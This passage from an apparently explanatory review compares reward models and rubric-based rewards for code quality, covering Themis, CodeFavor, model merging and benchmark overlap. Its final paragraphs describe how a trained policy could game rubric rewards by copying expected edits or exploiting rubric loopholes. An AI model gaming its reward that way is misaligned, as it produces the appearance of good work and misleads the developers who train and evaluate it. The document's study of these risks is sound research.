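| Correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Execution efficiency pairs only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
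| Memory efficiency pairs only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability pairs only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security pairs only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| Five single-criterion models, merged | 83.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 62.4 | 78.4 |

The model trained only on correctness pairs judges correctness almost as well as the full model, but it is about 25 points worse on execution efficiency and 24 on readability. Developers therefore can't expect a reward model trained on test results to learn the other qualities too. Security is a partial exception, perhaps because many security fixes add a missing check and so resemble bug fixes.

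The full model beat every single-criterion model on that model's own criterion. The gap was largest for readability, at 15 points. Paul and colleagues see this as evidence that learning each criterion helps with the others. But the full model also had far more training pairs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The table doesn't clearly support their conclusion that training on correctness transfers better to the other qualities than training on those qualities transfers to correctness. Readability training led to 76.6% accuracy on correctness, while correctness training led to 62.3% on readability. Correctness pairs may simply be easier, since existing reward models also do best on them.

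Criterion prompts raised the average from 87.9% to 89.8%. A prompt that listed all the criteria gave 88.2%, so most of the gain came from naming a single criterion at scoring time. The gain may be small because the researchers selected changes with a single purpose. If a commit only makes code more readable, a general measure of quality is enough to pick the newer version. Prompts should matter more for pairs such as A and B, where two criteria favour different programs. A benchmark of such pairs could test whether the ranking reverses when the prompt changes.

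Pairs from code history also cover languages where tests are hard to run. The model averaged 85.3% when trained on 50,000 pairs from all eight languages, but 78.6% when trained on 50,000 Python pairs, which left it at only about 70% on C# and C++.

### Why merging separate models failed

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one, so developers could train a separate reward model for each quality and merge them later. In Themis, the merged model averaged 77.1%, more than 10 points below the model trained on all the pairs without criterion prompts. It was also worse on every quality than the model trained for that quality alone.

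Paul and colleagues suspect that the models' scores were on different scales. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards a model for ranking the pairs correctly, but it only loosely controls how far apart the scores are. Suppose the correctness model scores program B 2 points above A, and the readability model scores A 10 points above B. If a developer averages the scores, A wins by 4 points, even though a larger scale doesn't mean that readability matters more. Merging weights is less predictable than averaging scores, but it has the same problem with scale.

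Merging worked better in CodeFavor. Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of a judge trained on commits and one trained on revisions. For judges that answer with one token, this beat training on the combined data by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Both judges had learned the same task, answering "A" or "B" for whichever criterion the prompt named, and their outputs were probabilities, so they shared a scale. The two projects also used different merging methods, so scale may not explain the whole difference.

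### Is the newer version really better?

A commit is weaker evidence than a direct comparison because it records only that someone changed the code, and the change may be a mistake. Themis excludes changes that the project later reversed, but a commit that introduced an unnoticed bug stays in the data. A commit can also mix purposes. If a developer fixes the empty-list crash and shortens the variable names at the same time, a model trained on the pair also learns that short names are better. The ratings by several models should remove many of these cases, but CodeFavor relies on a single model, which accepted nearly every commit.

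Filtering helps less when a change suits only one project. Suppose a developer at the shop changes the order-value function to return whole cents. The newer version is better for the shop but worse for the research company, which needs exact averages. Paul and colleagues told the model that writes the requests to make each one equally likely to lead a developer to either version. A request that mentioned whole cents would break this rule, so the training example omits the reason for the change. The reward model then learns that rounding is more correct in general.

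If the rating models lack the context for why the shop wants whole cents, they may reject the change, and the pair never enters the data. This prevents a misleading label but discards the project knowledge that makes code history attractive. Restricting the data to single files also excludes changes such as moving a duplicated function into a shared module, which can make code much easier to maintain.

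The MathlibPR study suggests how much the filtering matters. Its pairs weren't selected for a single, clear improvement, and small general-purpose models did no better than chance on them. Those models hadn't been trained for the task, though, so the contrast with Themis doesn't prove that filtering explains the difference.

### Testing on the same kind of history

The commits in Themis's training set and about two-fifths of the pairs in its benchmark come from the same mining procedure. Among the benchmark's readability pairs, 1,371 of 1,499 do. Paul and colleagues took the training commits from before March 2019 and the benchmark commits from different repositories, between June 2019 and January 2021. This keeps the model from memorising the answers, but both sets were selected with the same search terms and the same kind of filtering by language models. A reward model can therefore score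 well by learning which changes the procedure tends to select.

The other 128 readability pairs come from NoFunEval, an outside benchmark that also uses GitHub commits but confirms each improvement with the code analyser CodeQL. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two groups.

| Reward model | Mined pairs | NoFunEval pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, 0.6 billion parameters | 80.0 | 65.6 |
| Themis, 8 billion | 88.4 | 60.9 |
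| Themis, 32 billion | 90.2 | 59.4 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 75.0 | 57.0 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 77.5 | 53.9 |

All five models did worse on the outside pairs, so those pairs are probably harder. But larger Themis models improved only on the mined pairs. With 128 pairs, each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the order of the models there means little. The 27-point drop for the 8-billion-parameter model is too large to be due to chance, and its overall readability score of 86.1% probably overstates how well it judges readability elsewhere.

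The results for efficiency and security are more consistent. The same model scored 82.6% on efficiency pairs from EvalPerf, which isn't among its training sources, and 86.6% on the mined efficiency pairs. On security, it scored 94.8% on the CodePrefBench pairs and 92.7% on the mined pairs.

### Rubrics as rewards

Paul and colleagues tested Themis only as a scorer and didn't train a policy with it. Recent work that does train policies on several stated criteria often uses rubrics instead. A criterion prompt names a general quality, while a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular request must do. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum:

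reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Each s is a judge's score for one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. A rubric for the shop might give weight 3 to handling an empty list, 3 to returning whole cents, 1 to descriptive names and 1 to documentation. With the weighted sum divided by the total weight of 8, program A scores 0.25 and program B scores 0.375. The rubric can include the cents rule, which can't be inferred from either program. But a program with descriptive names and documentation that returns whole cents and crashes on an empty list scores 0.625, well above B, so high scores on other criteria can still make up for a crash in a weighted sum.

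Some researchers add a gate to prevent this. *PrismaCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that produces visual output, and gives a reward of 0 to any program that fails to run or display. A judge scores the rest with one rubric for the code and another for the result. Training then compares each program only with others written for the same request:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

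Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely. Gerek and colleagues found that scores from different rubrics aren't directly comparable, but this matters less here because every program in a group is scored with the same rubric. *PrismaCoder*'s gate only checks that the program runs. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends a stricter gate where possible, with preference rewards covering secondary goals and counting only when the code is correct.

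Developers can also combine several automatic checks without a judge. *CorrGRPO* (2026) trains Python models on seven rewards, including whether a program has the right format, compiles, runs and passes every test. These overlap, since a program must compile to run and must run to pass. Adding them would count some successes more than once, so the method adjusts for the correlation. Models trained this way solved more problems than models trained with either of two standard methods, at every size tested. The 7-billion-parameter model had the best correctness score, solving 24.1% of the problems in one benchmark, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the best efficiency score. Because these are different models, the figures don't show how much correctness any one model would have to give up for efficiency.

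Rubrics add less when good tests already exist. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 12,000 coding problems, using test results either alone or together with rubrics. Rubrics that scored the whole answer did no better than test results alone on two of four benchmarks. Rubrics that assigned credit to individual steps beat whole-answer rubrics on all four, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The benchmarks measured only whether programs passed tests, so they could not detect any gain in readability.

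A rubric can also score a software agent's work before there is a finished patch to test. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scores each of an agent's actions, giving a weight of 25% each to the information the action yields, its strategic value, and its avoidance of errors and repetition. The rubrics in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) are specific to each issue. They can list the files the agent should find and the kind of edit it should make, and require it to stay within a reasonable number of steps.

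The overly strict criteria described earlier could do more harm in training. Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the human-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues. These fixes pass all the tests but averaged only 0.82 out of 1, often because the rubric prescribed where or how much to edit. The researchers left training on these rubrics to future work, but a policy trained on them could raise its reward by copying the expected edit instead of finding a better one.

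Policies can also exploit what a rubric leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026), which isn't specific to code, points out that developers usually finalise rubrics before training without checking them for loopholes. Rubrics that change during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown. The paper's method instead searches for weaknesses while a model is writing the rubric, before reinforcement learning begins.
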